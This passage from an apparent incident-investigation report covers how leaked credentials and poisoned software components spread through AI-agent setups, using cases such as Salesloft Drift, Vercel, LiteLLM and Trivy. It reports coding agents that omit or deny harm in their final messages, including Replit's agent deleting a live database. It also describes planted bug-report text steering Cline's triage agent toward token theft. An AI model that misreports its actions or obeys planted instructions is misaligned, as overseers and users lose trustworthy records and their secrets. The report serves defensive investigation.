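In the dental case, the developer, the agent and the stranger all used the same key. The database log records them under one identity, so investigators can tell them apart only by time, address and the agent's transcript. The same happens wherever an agent uses its user's login. In Chen and colleagues' example of stolen cloud credentials, each step ran as an ordinary local action under the developer's own access, so the tool calls in the log looked legitimate.

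Browser agents cause the same difficulty for the owners of other sites, who have little evidence to tell whether a person or her agent used a valid sign-in. Australia's government began an investigation in September 2026 because an OpenAI agent had entered its health portals, including the one for Medicare statistics. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident offline, agents used the browser's saved sign-in to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions.

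If the log can't distinguish an agent's actions from its user's, an employee may be blamed for something her agent did, or may blame the agent for something she did. The best remedy is to give the agent its own identity before an incident. If the agent has to act as its user, the harness can attach an identifier to each call and write the same identifier in the transcript, so that investigators can match the two. Pustozerova and colleagues also want logs to record the access tokens used and the full chain of delegation, since a person may instruct one agent that instructs another. A log should probably hold only a fingerprint of each token, so that attackers can't steal tokens from it.

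A complete log may still be at the wrong level of detail. Pustozerova and colleagues give the example of a web agent whose log records a click on a certain region of a page, when the investigator needs to know that the agent pressed "approve". Saving a copy of the page with each click would show which button it clicked, but would take more storage.

### The agent's own account

The agent's final message is the quickest source to consult but one of the least reliable. Wang and colleagues rebuilt incidents and used ordinary code to determine whether harm had occurred by inspecting files, databases and sent mail, then compared the results with the agents' final messages. Agents running Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions (57%), and those running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49 (37%).

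An agent's closing message that reports no problems is not evidence that nothing went wrong. Some agents that leave out or deny harm may not know about it. If a test suite wipes a database that the live site also uses, the only output returned to the model may be that the tests passed, and the agent reports that. Other cases are harder to excuse, such as when the software company Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database in July 2025 and misreported what it had done. Wang and colleagues count omissions and denials together, so their figures don't show how often each happens. Their rates also come from simulated environments and may differ in real products.

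An explanation the agent gives later in answer to a question is new text, and Wang and colleagues don't accept it as evidence of a cause. The original message is still worth saving because it's evidence of what the developer knew. If she read on Friday that the bug was gone, the tests had passed and the new version was out, it's easier to understand why she didn't open the package.

### How far to trust public reports

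Investigators outside the company often have to start from news coverage. Wang and colleagues checked each of their 253 incident records against the most detailed source available, such as a company's own review or a researcher's disclosure. They left 168 records unchanged and corrected 76, most often because a figure, date or model name was wrong. The sources contradicted 2 more, and 7 remained unconfirmed. One of the contradicted records came from a headline about an AI agent deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

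About a third of the records had some problem. Press reports may not account for all of these problems, because AI agents collected the records and did most of the checking, and they could have introduced or missed errors. A record that "stood" matches its best source, but that source is often the company whose system failed. Even errors that seem minor can mislead an investigation, because an investigator who reruns an incident on the wrong model may wrongly clear the one that failed, and a wrong date can make a repair appear to come before the fault it fixed.

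Omissions in reports are probably a bigger problem than errors. Wang and colleagues found that reports seldom include the model version, the system prompt, the harness, the earlier conversation or the tool output just before the harmful step. Current models didn't at first repeat the harm described in 51 of the reports. For 11 of those, the missing information was a product detail, such as whether a chat window loads images automatically, which can send data to an attacker without the user clicking anything.

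### What reporting proposals and laws require

Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish what a firm should log from what it should disclose, since an attacker could cause an incident just to force a company to publish confidential details about its system. For routine reports they suggest fixed categories with no narrative text, and more detail only where someone needs to reproduce the incident or argue it in court. Their model is European aviation, where reporting is partly mandatory and partly voluntary, authorities remove identifying details, and people aren't punished for reporting. Fixed categories would protect firms, but a category such as "prompt injection" would leave out details such as whether an attack used image loading, so outside researchers still couldn't reconstruct many incidents.

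Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems have had to report serious incidents since 2 August 2026. The European Commission released draft guidance and a reporting template before that date. The duty applies only when harm occurs, so it does not cover a vulnerability that researchers find before anyone exploits it, as with EchoLeak in Microsoft's Copilot.

The Act also requires automatic logs, which firms must keep for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the relevant articles don't prescribe fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. Six months may also be too short if an attacker plants instructions in an agent's memory a little at a time. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed the logging articles and other high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028 (Osborne Clarke, 2026). Until then,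 a provider may have to report an incident without having been required to keep the logs that would explain it.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more detailed instructions for companies that train the most advanced models. The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, and its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories to the chapter commit to reporting nine kinds of information about a serious incident, including a root-cause analysis. The analysis must describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed.

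The root-cause analysis isn't part of the first report, which covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the response. The deadline runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
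| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

Companies then update the report at least every four weeks and submit a final report with the root-cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must note what information they don't yet have and keep their documentation for at least five years. The drafters want records kept in advance because, by the time a company learns of an incident, the relevant information may be lost, overwritten or scattered.

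The first report sensibly leaves out the cause, since a cause given within five days would often be a guess. The end of the process is weaker, because an incident counts as resolved once the company has adopted corrective measures. The company can therefore choose its repair up to 60 days before it has to submit the full analysis behind it.

The required analysis also focuses on the model. If the dental case fell under the Code, the model's provider would have to explain why the model chose the upload and what text it had read. But the provider would have no access to the firm's project folder or database settings, so it might never learn that the key opened the real database or that the database accepted connections from anywhere. The regulator would need the dental firm's records to find either root cause.

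## Tracing a stolen or leaked credential

The dental firm's database log records the intruder's first login, at 16:31 on Friday, as an ordinary successful one, with no failed attempts or errors to start from. Investigators have to trace the credential back to where the intruder got it and forward to everything it gave access to.

Six questions cover the route. For the dental firm, each answer points to a different condition that someone could have changed.

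| Question | The dental firm's answer | Condition it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Which identity acted? | One database login, which the developer, the agent and the stranger all used | Users and programs share a login |
| Where could someone read its secret? | In a settings file in the project folder | The firm keeps a working key among its code |
| How did the secret leave? | The agent uploaded the whole folder to a public site | Nobody scans a package before release |
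| What did it allow? | Reading every patient record | The test key opens the real database |
| How long did it work? | Until the firm disabled it on Monday at 09:05 | The key has no expiry date |
| Why did nobody notice? | The alerts arrived at the weekend | Nobody is on duty to read them |

Some of these conditions are only contributing factors. With separate logins, the stranger would still have found the key and copied the records, but the firm would have identified his session faster. An expiry date would have kept him out only if it fell before 16:31 that Friday.

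Investigators find more if they ask where someone could have read the secret before they ask how it left. Starting with how it left leads them to the agent's upload and a recommendation to scan packages, which would miss the copies on the developers' laptops and in their backups.

### Salesloft Drift: one supplier's tokens, many companies

In August 2025 a thief copied data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, which hold records of their customers, sales and support requests. The thief used credentials belonging to Drift, a website chat agent owned by Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. Customers had connected Drift to Salesforce through OAuth, a standard in which a service gives a program a token that lets it act in a user's account without the user's password.

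The thief's requests therefore reached Salesforce under Drift's identity, which the customers had approved. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives Google's account of the theft and lists the network addresses and program names the thief used, so that customers could find those requests in their logs. Most of the addresses were exit points of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. If the customers' accounts had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own servers, requests from those addresses would have failed.

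The thief could copy the tokens because Salesloft kept them in Drift's AWS environment. According to SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), most customers probably thought of Drift as an approved app inside Salesforce, but by connecting it they had extended their own trust boundary into Salesloft's cloud. Each company had separately made a fairly small decision to connect a chat tool, but the thief could reach all of them with the tokens from one store.

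The evidence on how the tokens were stolen is weaker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company as saying that an intruder had access to its GitHub account, where it kept its code, between March and June 2025. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated jobs, then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens. CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into either the GitHub account or the AWS environment, or why the tokens were stored there. The downloaded code may have contained an AWS key, as often happens, but this is unconfirmed. The repair would be different if, say, the intruder had stolen an employee's AWS password.

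The stolen tokens gave different access depending on the connection. Through Salesforce, the thief exported large amounts of data and then searched it for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Larsen and colleagues judge that harvesting such credentials was the main aim. SpecterOps adds that many organisations had stored them in Salesforce records, including in comments on support cases. The thief also had tokens for Drift's e-mail connection, stolen from the same supplier, but these gave access only to Google accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift. This narrower permission limited the damage to a very small number of mailboxes.

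Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token on 20 August, twelve days after the earliest known theft. They had to revoke both access tokens and refresh tokens. An access token may work for only an hour or so, but a program often also holds a refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens without asking the user again. A thief with a refresh token can do the same, so short-lived access tokens alone give little protection.

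Larsen and colleagues don't explain why the thefts went unnoticed for so long, though an approved app reading records looks like normal activity. The thief also deleted the export jobs, but the logs survived.

Salesloft also wrongly indicated at first that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, after confirming the theft of the e-mail tokens, Google advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. The first estimate of who was affected was based on the harm already seen in Salesforce. An estimate based on where the tokens were stored would have included every connection from the start.

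Salesloft and its customers would reasonably name different root causes. Salesloft could have stored the tokens more safely. Its customers had no control over that, but they could have kept AWS keys out of their support records. The thief would still have gotten the records, but couldn't have used them to get into the customers' other systems.

### Vercel: a breach that began at an AI tool

In April 2026 an intruder gained access to settings belonging to some customers of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies. Press reports traced the break-in to an AI tool from a small company called Context.ai, and Vercel's security bulletin confirms this (Vercel, 2026). A Vercel employee used the tool, and the intruder used the compromise of Context.ai to take over that employee's Google Workspace account. From there the intruder entered the employee's Vercel account, and then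 a Vercel environment where they could read customers' settings.

Each step used a different valid identity. An investigator who looked only at the last steps would have found a colleague's account and might have suspected the colleague. To trace the attack to Context.ai, investigators had to ask how someone else gained control of that account.

The Hacker News (2026) quotes Context.ai's bulletin on the start of the attack chain. The company had found and blocked an intruder in its AWS environment in March. It later learned that the intruder had probably also taken OAuth tokens belonging to some users of its consumer product, and it says one of these tokens appears to have given access to Vercel's Google Workspace. If the intruder first used the token after March, blocking the intrusion had not disabled the stolen tokens. Trend Micro, a security company, dates the start to an infection with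 password-stealing malware at Context.ai in about February. Vercel's bulletin does not mention that earlier stage, so this claim has weaker support than the rest of the chain.

Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, so a review of Vercel's suppliers would probably have missed the connection, which an employee had created by using Context.ai's tool. To find such connections, companies have to list the apps that have access to their staff's accounts, and Vercel advised Google Workspace administrators to check for the Context.ai app. Administrators can also restrict which outside apps staff may connect, but staff then have to wait for approval before trying a new tool.

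The intruder read customers' environment variables, the settings a program reads when it runs, which often include keys to databases and other services. Vercel let customers mark a variable as sensitive, after which nobody could read its value back. The intruder decrypted variables without that mark. Vercel called them "non-sensitive" in its bulletin, but the term refers only to the setting, and Vercel told customers to treat any API keys, tokens and database credentials among them as exposed. Variables were unmarked by default, so a customer who never noticed the option would have left any database key readable. That default therefore seems a good candidate for a root cause of the customers' losses. Vercel has since introduced stronger defaults.

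Vercel also warned customers that deleting a project, or even their whole account, would not remove the risk. A database key copied from Vercel still works after the deletion, so the customer has to replace it at the database.

Vercel widened its search of its request logs and its records of who had read environment variables, and found a few more accounts that the intruder had compromised. It also found a few accounts with signs of compromise that appeared unrelated and did not seem to have begun on its systems. Once a large breach is public, people are likely to blame it for any stolen key found at an affected customer. Customers in the unrelated group who accepted that explanation would have replaced their Vercel keys without fixing the real leak.

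### Five minutes, and what revocation can still do

The stranger in the dental case logged in 46 minutes after the upload. Software can now do this much faster. ARTEX is an open-source program for testing an organisation's defences. Its language-model agents plan and carry out an attack to reach a goal the operator sets. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026), it appeared on GitHub in July 2026 and attackers were using it within weeks. Its developer later closed the project, but by then others had made more than 12,000 copies.

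Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) described attackers using ARTEX to search GitHub for the secrets that applications use to prove their identity. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) reported one case in which an agent found such a secret and signed in as the application. Five minutes after the search started, the agent began taking data from a key vault, a cloud service for storing secrets. Some of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the vault's interface, but about 28 seconds later it succeeded with the right version, without human intervention.

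Accounts differ on whether the agent in this case was running ARTEX. Help Net Security presents it as part of a campaign built on ARTEX, while Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says that Microsoft attributed it to agentic software in general. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that the five-minute figure comes from one observed case and is not an average. The FBI has reported that some ARTEX intrusions took just under three hours to go from initial targeting to privileged access.

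The five minutes also start when the agent begins its search. The secret may have been public for a day or for three years before that, and revoking it during that time would have prevented the theft. Revocation is therefore still a good safeguard against old leaks. It fails once an agent has found the secret, because a person will need more than five minutes to read an alert, work out whose key it is and ask for permission to disable it.

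In a case like Microsoft's, the two hours the team took to revoke the secret were a contributing factor at most, because thirty minutes would also have been too late. The slow response would be a root cause only if a faster one was realistic and would have come before the search, for example if GitHub had raised an alert months earlier and nobody had acted on it. Investigators should check for such an alert, because GitHub's scanner runs free on public repositories and searches a repository's full history and every branch.

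Deleting a leaked key from the code does not revoke it. Git, the version-control system most programmers use, stores every earlier version of the code, so the deleted key can still be read there. GitGuardian, a company that sells secret-scanning software, tested this by hiding nine credentials in a simulated repository and giving it to an agent running ARTEX without a dedicated scanner. In every run in which the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine, including a key that the developer had removed in the next saved version. It began searching for secrets within 13 seconds, even when the instructions had not mentioned them. The model declined to use the credentials it found, so the test measures only discovery.

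Revocation also can't undo what an intruder did while the credential worked. In October 2026 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 and describes as aligned with the Chinese state obtained credentials for cloud applications made by ConnectWise, which supplies software to IT companies. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. The group's agents also guessed passwords more than 151,000 times without success, but the application credentials didn't need a user to sign in. Huntress, a security firm, counted more than 300 customers where sign-ins from the attackers' address succeeded. In one customer's account, it watched an application give itself the highest administrator role. The intruders had added new secrets to that account that were due to expire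 in 2028. Revoking the ConnectWise credential would not have disabled those secrets, so after every revocation investigators have to look for keys, accounts and roles that the stolen identity created.

Companies also have a legitimate reason to hesitate before revoking a key. If the dental firm's live service used the same key as the tests, disabling that key on Friday evening would have stopped appointment bookings at every practice. To revoke keys quickly, a firm has to know beforehand which programs depend on each one.

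### How many secrets leak, and how long they work

GitGuardian's 2026 *State of Secrets Sprawl* report counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code during 2025, 34% more than in 2024. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), which proposes safer credentials for agents, cites the same total and adds that leaked secrets for AI services rose by 81%.

The total of 28.65 million certainly overstates how many of these secrets could do harm, but it doesn't show by how much. Ganesan also reports 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which only 2,117, about 9%, were valid. The share may be quite different elsewhere, and a scanner can't easily test a key to a private database.

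Figures on how long leaked secrets keep working are more useful for an investigation. When GitGuardian retested keys it had confirmed as valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026. *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that GitGuardian also found 474 leaked keys that still worked for GitHub Apps, which are programs that act on code repositories. Some of these keys had administrator access. GitGuardian has a commercial interest in alarming figures, but retesting a known key gives a fairly clear result. An investigator who finds a suspicious login should look back through years of code, since the leak may well have happened before the team now responsible for the key was formed.

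Agents increase the number of secrets in use because each tool they connect to may need one. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, in which 88% required credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, while only 8.5% used OAuth. These figures don't show how many keys have leaked, and many open-source servers may have few users. They suggest that a developer who connects an agent to several tools will usually end up with several long-lasting secrets on her laptop.

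### Four ways in which agent credentials fail

Ganesan examines five incidents involving coding agents or developers' credentials and sorts the failures into four classes. A bearer secret (first row below) works for anyone who presents it.

| Class | What goes wrong | Example among Ganesan's five incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Readable bearer secrets | The agent, the programs it starts and other software on the machine can all read a credential that works from anywhere | Malicious packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines |
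| Controls inside the agent | Safeguards run in the process they are meant to restrain, so text that subverts the agent can switch them off | Settings files in a code repository bypassed the prompts that ask whether to trust it |
| Over-broad scope | A credential permits more than the task needs and lasts much longer | A planted issue led an agent to publish the contents of private repositories, because one token covered everything its user could reach |
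| Missing attribution | The service can't tell an agent from its user, and nothing ties an action to the person who authorised it | None |

The classes match the six questions fairly well. Readable secrets correspond to where someone could read the credential, over-broad scope to what it allowed and how long it worked, and missing attribution to which identity acted. The table has no example of missing attribution because Ganesan doesn't name it as the root cause of any of the five incidents. It will usually be a contributing factor, as the dental firm's shared login was.

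When a control appears in a list of safeguards, it is easy to miss that it sits inside the agent. Suppose the dental firm had told its agent never to upload files containing keys, and the harness had read that rule from the project folder. Anyone who could change files in the folder could then have removed the rule. An investigator should ask whether the agent, or text that the agent reads, could have changed each safeguard. Neither could change a limit that the database enforces.

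Ganesan chose the five incidents partly to illustrate different mechanisms, so they don't show how common each class is. The scheme also fits Salesloft Drift only loosely. Drift's tokens were readable bearer secrets, and at least some had a broad scope, but none of the four classes covers a single supplier holding every customer's tokens, which is what allowed one break-in to lead to thefts from many companies.

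### Safer credentials, and what they cost

A short-lived credential gives a thief less time to use it. If the dental firm's database had issued a new one-hour key each time the tests ran, the key from the 15:37 run would have expired at 16:37, six minutes after the stranger first logged in. He took a whole weekend to copy the records, but a program could probably copy 4,000 of them in six minutes. A 15-minute key would have expired at 15:52, before he logged in. To use that key in time, an agent as fast as the one in Microsoft's case would have had to start its search within two minutes of the upload.

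Keys that expire need a service to issue them, and everything that depends on that service stops when it does. Long tasks also need a way to renew their keys, which a thief can use too. In November 2026 someone published two malicious versions of Microsoft's package for building agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the code tried to request new tokens from cloud services as well as stealing stored ones. StepSecurity, one of the firms that analysed it, could not confirm that any service had issued one. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder concluded that a build system able to request new tokens "is itself a credential". StepSecurity also warned that replacing the stored secrets would not cancel tokens already issued.

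With managed identities, Microsoft's cloud recognises a running program and gives it a token on request, so developers have no secret to leave in a folder. If the dental firm had used one, its upload would not have exposed a credential. Managed identities have the same limit, though, because malicious code inside the program could still request a token.

Narrow scope limits the damage however quickly a thief uses the credential. A key to a test database would have been harmless no matter how long the stranger had it. But someone has to decide which permissions each task needs, and an agent that lacks one will fail partway through its work. If this happens often enough, someone will probably grant it every permission to stop the complaints. Narrow scope also can't protect data that the task needs. An agent that answers support requests needs a token that lets it read them, including any passwords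 that customers have pasted into them.

Hardware-bound credentials are meant to make copying pointless. A chip creates a private key that never leaves it. When the agent tries to use a service, the service sends a random challenge, the chip signs it together with the service's address, and the service checks the signature against the public half of the key. Passkeys, which people use to sign in to websites without a password, already work this way, but they need a person to touch or unlock a device each time. In Ganesan's design, a person signs a statement once that sets out which services the agent may use, for which actions and until when. That statement covers routine requests, while risky ones, such as publishing a package, need a new approval from the person's own device. The harness reads the service's address from the live connection, so planted text can't cause the model to sign in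 to an impostor with a key meant for the real service.

Ganesan has not built the full system and argues for its security informally, without tests. The design does not address some threats, including an intruder with administrator rights on the developer's machine and a person who knowingly approves something harmful. Planted text could still lead an agent to misuse the services it is allowed to use. Malicious code running beside the agent couldn't copy the key, but it could request signatures from the chip. The design refuses requests from programs it did not start, but Ganesan acknowledges this check is weaker on some operating systems. The design also depends on people reading the approval requests.

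At Salesloft, this kind of binding would have helped only partly. An intruder inside Drift's cloud environment might still have been able to send requests from there, but could not have taken tokens and used them from other addresses for days. Every service that Drift connected to would also have had to support the binding. For services that don't support it, Ganesan proposes that a separate program hold ordinary tokens. This keeps the tokens from the model, but anyone who obtains them can still use them.

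The dental firm could get part of the benefit much more cheaply by limiting which machines can connect to its database, since a stranger with the key would first have to break into one of those machines. Developers who work from home would need a secure connection to the office network, and someone would have to keep the list of approved machines up to date.

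## Tracing a malicious or altered software component

The dental firm's stranger could read one database with the key he found. If he had found the firm's upload token for the public registry, he could have altered the client library, and every practice that updated it would have run his code. Investigators of such a case usually start from a single machine that behaves oddly. They work back to whoever altered the component and forward to everyone who installed it, in five steps:

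1. Identify the exact file that ran. A version number may not be enough, because some version labels can point to different code on different days, so investigators record the file's hash. A package cache or build log may still have the details. A lock file, which lists the version and hash of every package a project installs, shows what should have run.
2. Compare the file with its source code and with the previous release.
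3. Find who could publish it, counting stored tokens and automated jobs as well as people. The publisher may not be a person at all, since an Anthropic model published a malicious package during a misconfigured test in 2026, as a later section describes.
4. Follow the build system back. Any component that ran within reach of the publishing credentials could have stolen them, so investigators repeat the first three steps for each one.
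5. List everyone downstream, including people who installed the component only because another package needed it.

The fourth step can lead through several organisations. In March 2026 it led from an AI package to a security scanner, and then to a break-in the month before.

### LiteLLM: from the package to the build system

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets one program send requests to many companies' language models. It needs a key for each company, so a machine that runs it may hold many keys. At 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026, someone uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. Version 1.82.8 followed soon afterwards. Both versions contained code that collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to a server outside LiteLLM's control.

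A researcher at the company FutureSearch found the malicious code in litellm because a bug made it start copies of itself until his machine crashed. Trend Micro argues that better-written code would have gone unnoticed. The first report named only one of the two bad versions. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), a log of the day's events, added the other at 12:30 UTC. Half an hour later it recorded that someone had closed the public bug report from the owner's account, which FutureSearch took as a sign that attackers controlled the account. During an attack like this, investigators shouldn't assume that messages from a maintainer's account come from the maintainer.

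According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), nobody had added malicious code to the project's main branch, and the attacker seems to have uploaded the malicious packages directly to PyPI, bypassing the official build. Checking only the public code would therefore not have revealed the attack. To clear earlier releases, the company hashed each published file, searched it for known traces of the attack, and compared its contents with the matching saved version of the code. The 20 PyPI releases before the attack all passed.

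LiteLLM first suspected that someone had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), a later account by the company's two senior executives, instead attributes the compromise to Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that ran in the build system. It says that a compromised copy of Trivy read the publishing credentials, which the build system kept as fixed secrets in an environment that all its steps shared. Dholakia and Jaff present this explanation as their current understanding and say that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, was still working to confirm the source. They don't say which version of Trivy ran or when, so the first step of the procedure remained incomplete for the most important component.

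### How long, and how many?

LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives more than 119,000 downloads and a period of 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. Nearly half of that time passed after the first user reported the malware.

PyPI's account is probably right, since PyPI imposed the quarantine, and the download figures support it. Trend Micro counted about 3.4 million downloads of LiteLLM in one day, or roughly 2,400 a minute. At that rate, all versions together would have about 95,000 downloads in 40 minutes, fewer than PyPI counted for the malicious versions alone. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports just over 40,000 downloads. BestHub's *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes* gives 46,996 for a 46-minute window, so the lower counts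 may cover only the start of the exposure.

A firm checking its own machines should use the longest exposure window that any source has reported. LiteLLM tells users to check any installation made before 16:00 UTC, by which time the files were gone from the registry. The number of downloads is not the number of victims, because automated build systems may download a package many times a day. The harm per copy also varies, since one copy on a busy server could expose more keys than a hundred on test machines.

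PyPI also estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned, so they fetched the newest version. It divided the malicious downloads by the usual number of installations in the same period. With Trend Micro's higher daily figure, the share would be closer to a third. On either estimate, many machines installed new code within hours of its release without anyone choosing to.

### Back to Trivy, and to February

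Aqua Security, a security company, maintains the open-source scanner Trivy. On 19 March an attacker published a malicious version of the program, 0.69.4, and altered two Trivy "actions", which are ready-made steps that developers add to automated jobs on GitHub. Users usually refer to an action by a tag, a version label such as 0.34.0, and anyone with enough access to the project can move a tag to different code. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) says that the attacker moved 76 of the 77 tags on one action and all 7 on the other. Builds that had used the same version number for months fetched malicious code on their next run, without anyone upgrading. The code stole secrets before running the normal scan, so the results looked as expected.

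The attacker had also copied the authors, dates and messages of the original code changes. A careful comparison would still reveal the forgeries, because GitHub had signed the originals but not the copies, and changes supposedly made in 2021 or 2022 were built on one dated March 2026.

The maintainers' advisory, GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), gives separate exposure times for each component:

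| Component | Available from (UTC) | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 March, 18:22 | about 3 hours |
| Action that installs Trivy | 19 March, 17:43 | about 4 hours |
| Action that runs Trivy | 19 March, 17:43 | about 12 hours |
| Trivy images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | 22 March, 15:43 | about 10 hours |

According to Aqua Security's timeline, its team had contained the attack by about 20:38 UTC on 19 March, but in the advisory, the exposure window in the third row ends at 05:40 the next morning. A user who relied on the company's timeline would have missed about nine hours of possible exposure.

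The attack began in late February, when someone exploited a misconfigured automated job and stole a powerful access token. ARMO, a security vendor, attributes that break-in to an autonomous AI agent called hackerbot-claw and says the attacker deleted all 178 of Trivy's releases on GitHub. Aqua Security refers only to "attackers". The maintainers disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced their credentials, but did not revoke the old ones all at once. According to the advisory, this took a few days, during which an attacker with a still-valid token could have read the new credentials.

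This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. BoostSecurity Labs, a research group, first wrote that the maintainers had never replaced the main stolen token. It corrected this after another researcher noticed that scheduled jobs had failed around 28 February and then recovered, as they would if the token had been replaced. The group says how the attacker regained access is an open question. The 19 March clean-up was also incomplete. Three days later, the attacker used separate stolen credentials for Docker Hub, a site that distributes software images, to publish the last two images in the table.

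### Which condition would have stopped each link

| Link | What happened | Condition that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Late February | An outsider got a powerful token from an automated job | Jobs that outsiders can influence hold no powerful tokens |
| From 1 March | Trivy's maintainers replaced credentials over several days | They revoke every old credential at once (if this was the route back in) |
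| 19 March | The attacker moved version tags | Users refer to actions by hash |
| Between 19 and 24 March | A malicious Trivy read LiteLLM's publishing credentials | The scan runs where it can't reach them |
| 24 March | The attacker uploaded packages with stolen credentials | LiteLLM has no long-lived upload credentials |
| 24 March | Users' machines installed the newest version | Users install from a lock file, or wait some days before upgrading |

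Dholakia and Jaff list the shared environment, the fixed credentials and the unpinned copy of Trivy as "contributing factors". Under this report's definitions, they look more like root causes, because LiteLLM could have changed each one and any of the changes would probably have prevented the release. The fixed credentials are the least certain of the three. Trivy's maintainers removed the last malicious image about 33 hours before the LiteLLM upload, so a credential that expired after an hour would have been useless by then, unless LiteLLM's build used a cached copy of the image. But a malicious scanner in a shared environment might have requested a new credential.

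Separating the scan from the release is the stronger fix, because it also protects against other compromised scanners. Pinning Trivy would have kept out this compromised version until someone updated the pin. LiteLLM is doing both. It now runs tests, scans and releases in isolated environments, and published its first release under this system on 30 March.

### Who was downstream

LiteLLM warned that people could have received the malicious versions through agent frameworks or MCP servers that depend on it, perhaps without knowing they used LiteLLM. BestHub counts 2,337 packages that list LiteLLM as a direct dependency, of which 2,054 allowed the malicious version because they set no upper limit on the version number.

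The same campaign reached telnyx, another Python package, where the malicious release stayed up for 3 hours and 42 minutes. Microsoft (2026) reported that it had spread to KICS, another security scanner, and by 27 April to a package from the password manager Bitwarden. An investigator at LiteLLM who concluded only that its PyPI credentials had leaked could have replaced them and warned LiteLLM's users, but would have had no reason to warn Trivy's other users, who had to treat every secret the scanner could access as stolen.

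### Cline: a bug report in the release process

Cline is a coding agent that developers install in their code editor or run from the command line. Its maintainers used another agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to sort bug reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report and plant an instruction in it for that agent to read.

Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, disclosed that from 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026, such an instruction could have led to a malicious release of Cline. The sorting agent ran with broad privileges in GitHub's build service and could alter a cache, a store of files that jobs reuse to save time. The jobs that published Cline's nightly test versions used the same cache and held publishing tokens. A token for test versions could also publish a normal release, because the registries did not distinguish between the two.

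According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the company did not address a 1 January report of the problem until 9 February, and its attempt to replace the token for npm, the JavaScript registry, failed. On 17 February someone used the token to publish Cline 2.3.0. Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company's account, says the release differed from the previous one only in an added script that installed OpenClaw, an open agent system. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later. By then developers had downloaded the release roughly 4,000 times, according to StepSecurity figures in Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

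Rizwan writes that the release delivered no malicious code. This is true of OpenClaw itself, but the release installed an agent that developers had not asked for, and the attacker could have used the same token to publish a credential stealer. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* describes the route through the sorting agent as reported rather than established.

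If the token was stolen by that route, the planted text was the trigger. The shared cache was a root cause, and so was the failure to replace the token, since the attacker used the old token eight days after the maintainers had fixed the weakness. The slow response to the January report is harder to classify because the weakness had already existed for eleven days by then, so an attacker could have taken the token before the report. In that case, a faster fix would have helped only if the maintainers had also replaced the token successfully.

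Trivy's maintainers made a mistake similar to Cline's. Both teams knew about the weakness before the malicious release and believed they had replaced the exposed credentials. Checking that the service refuses the old credential takes about a minute and would have caught Cline's mistake.

### Worms and coding assistants' settings

PyPI describes a cycle in which malicious code in a popular package collects tokens from developers' machines, and the attacker uses those tokens to alter more packages, which then collect more tokens. A worm automates this cycle. In May and June 2026, the worms Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma spread through developers' software. The incidents involved two OpenAI employees' devices and the abuse of coding assistants' configuration files.

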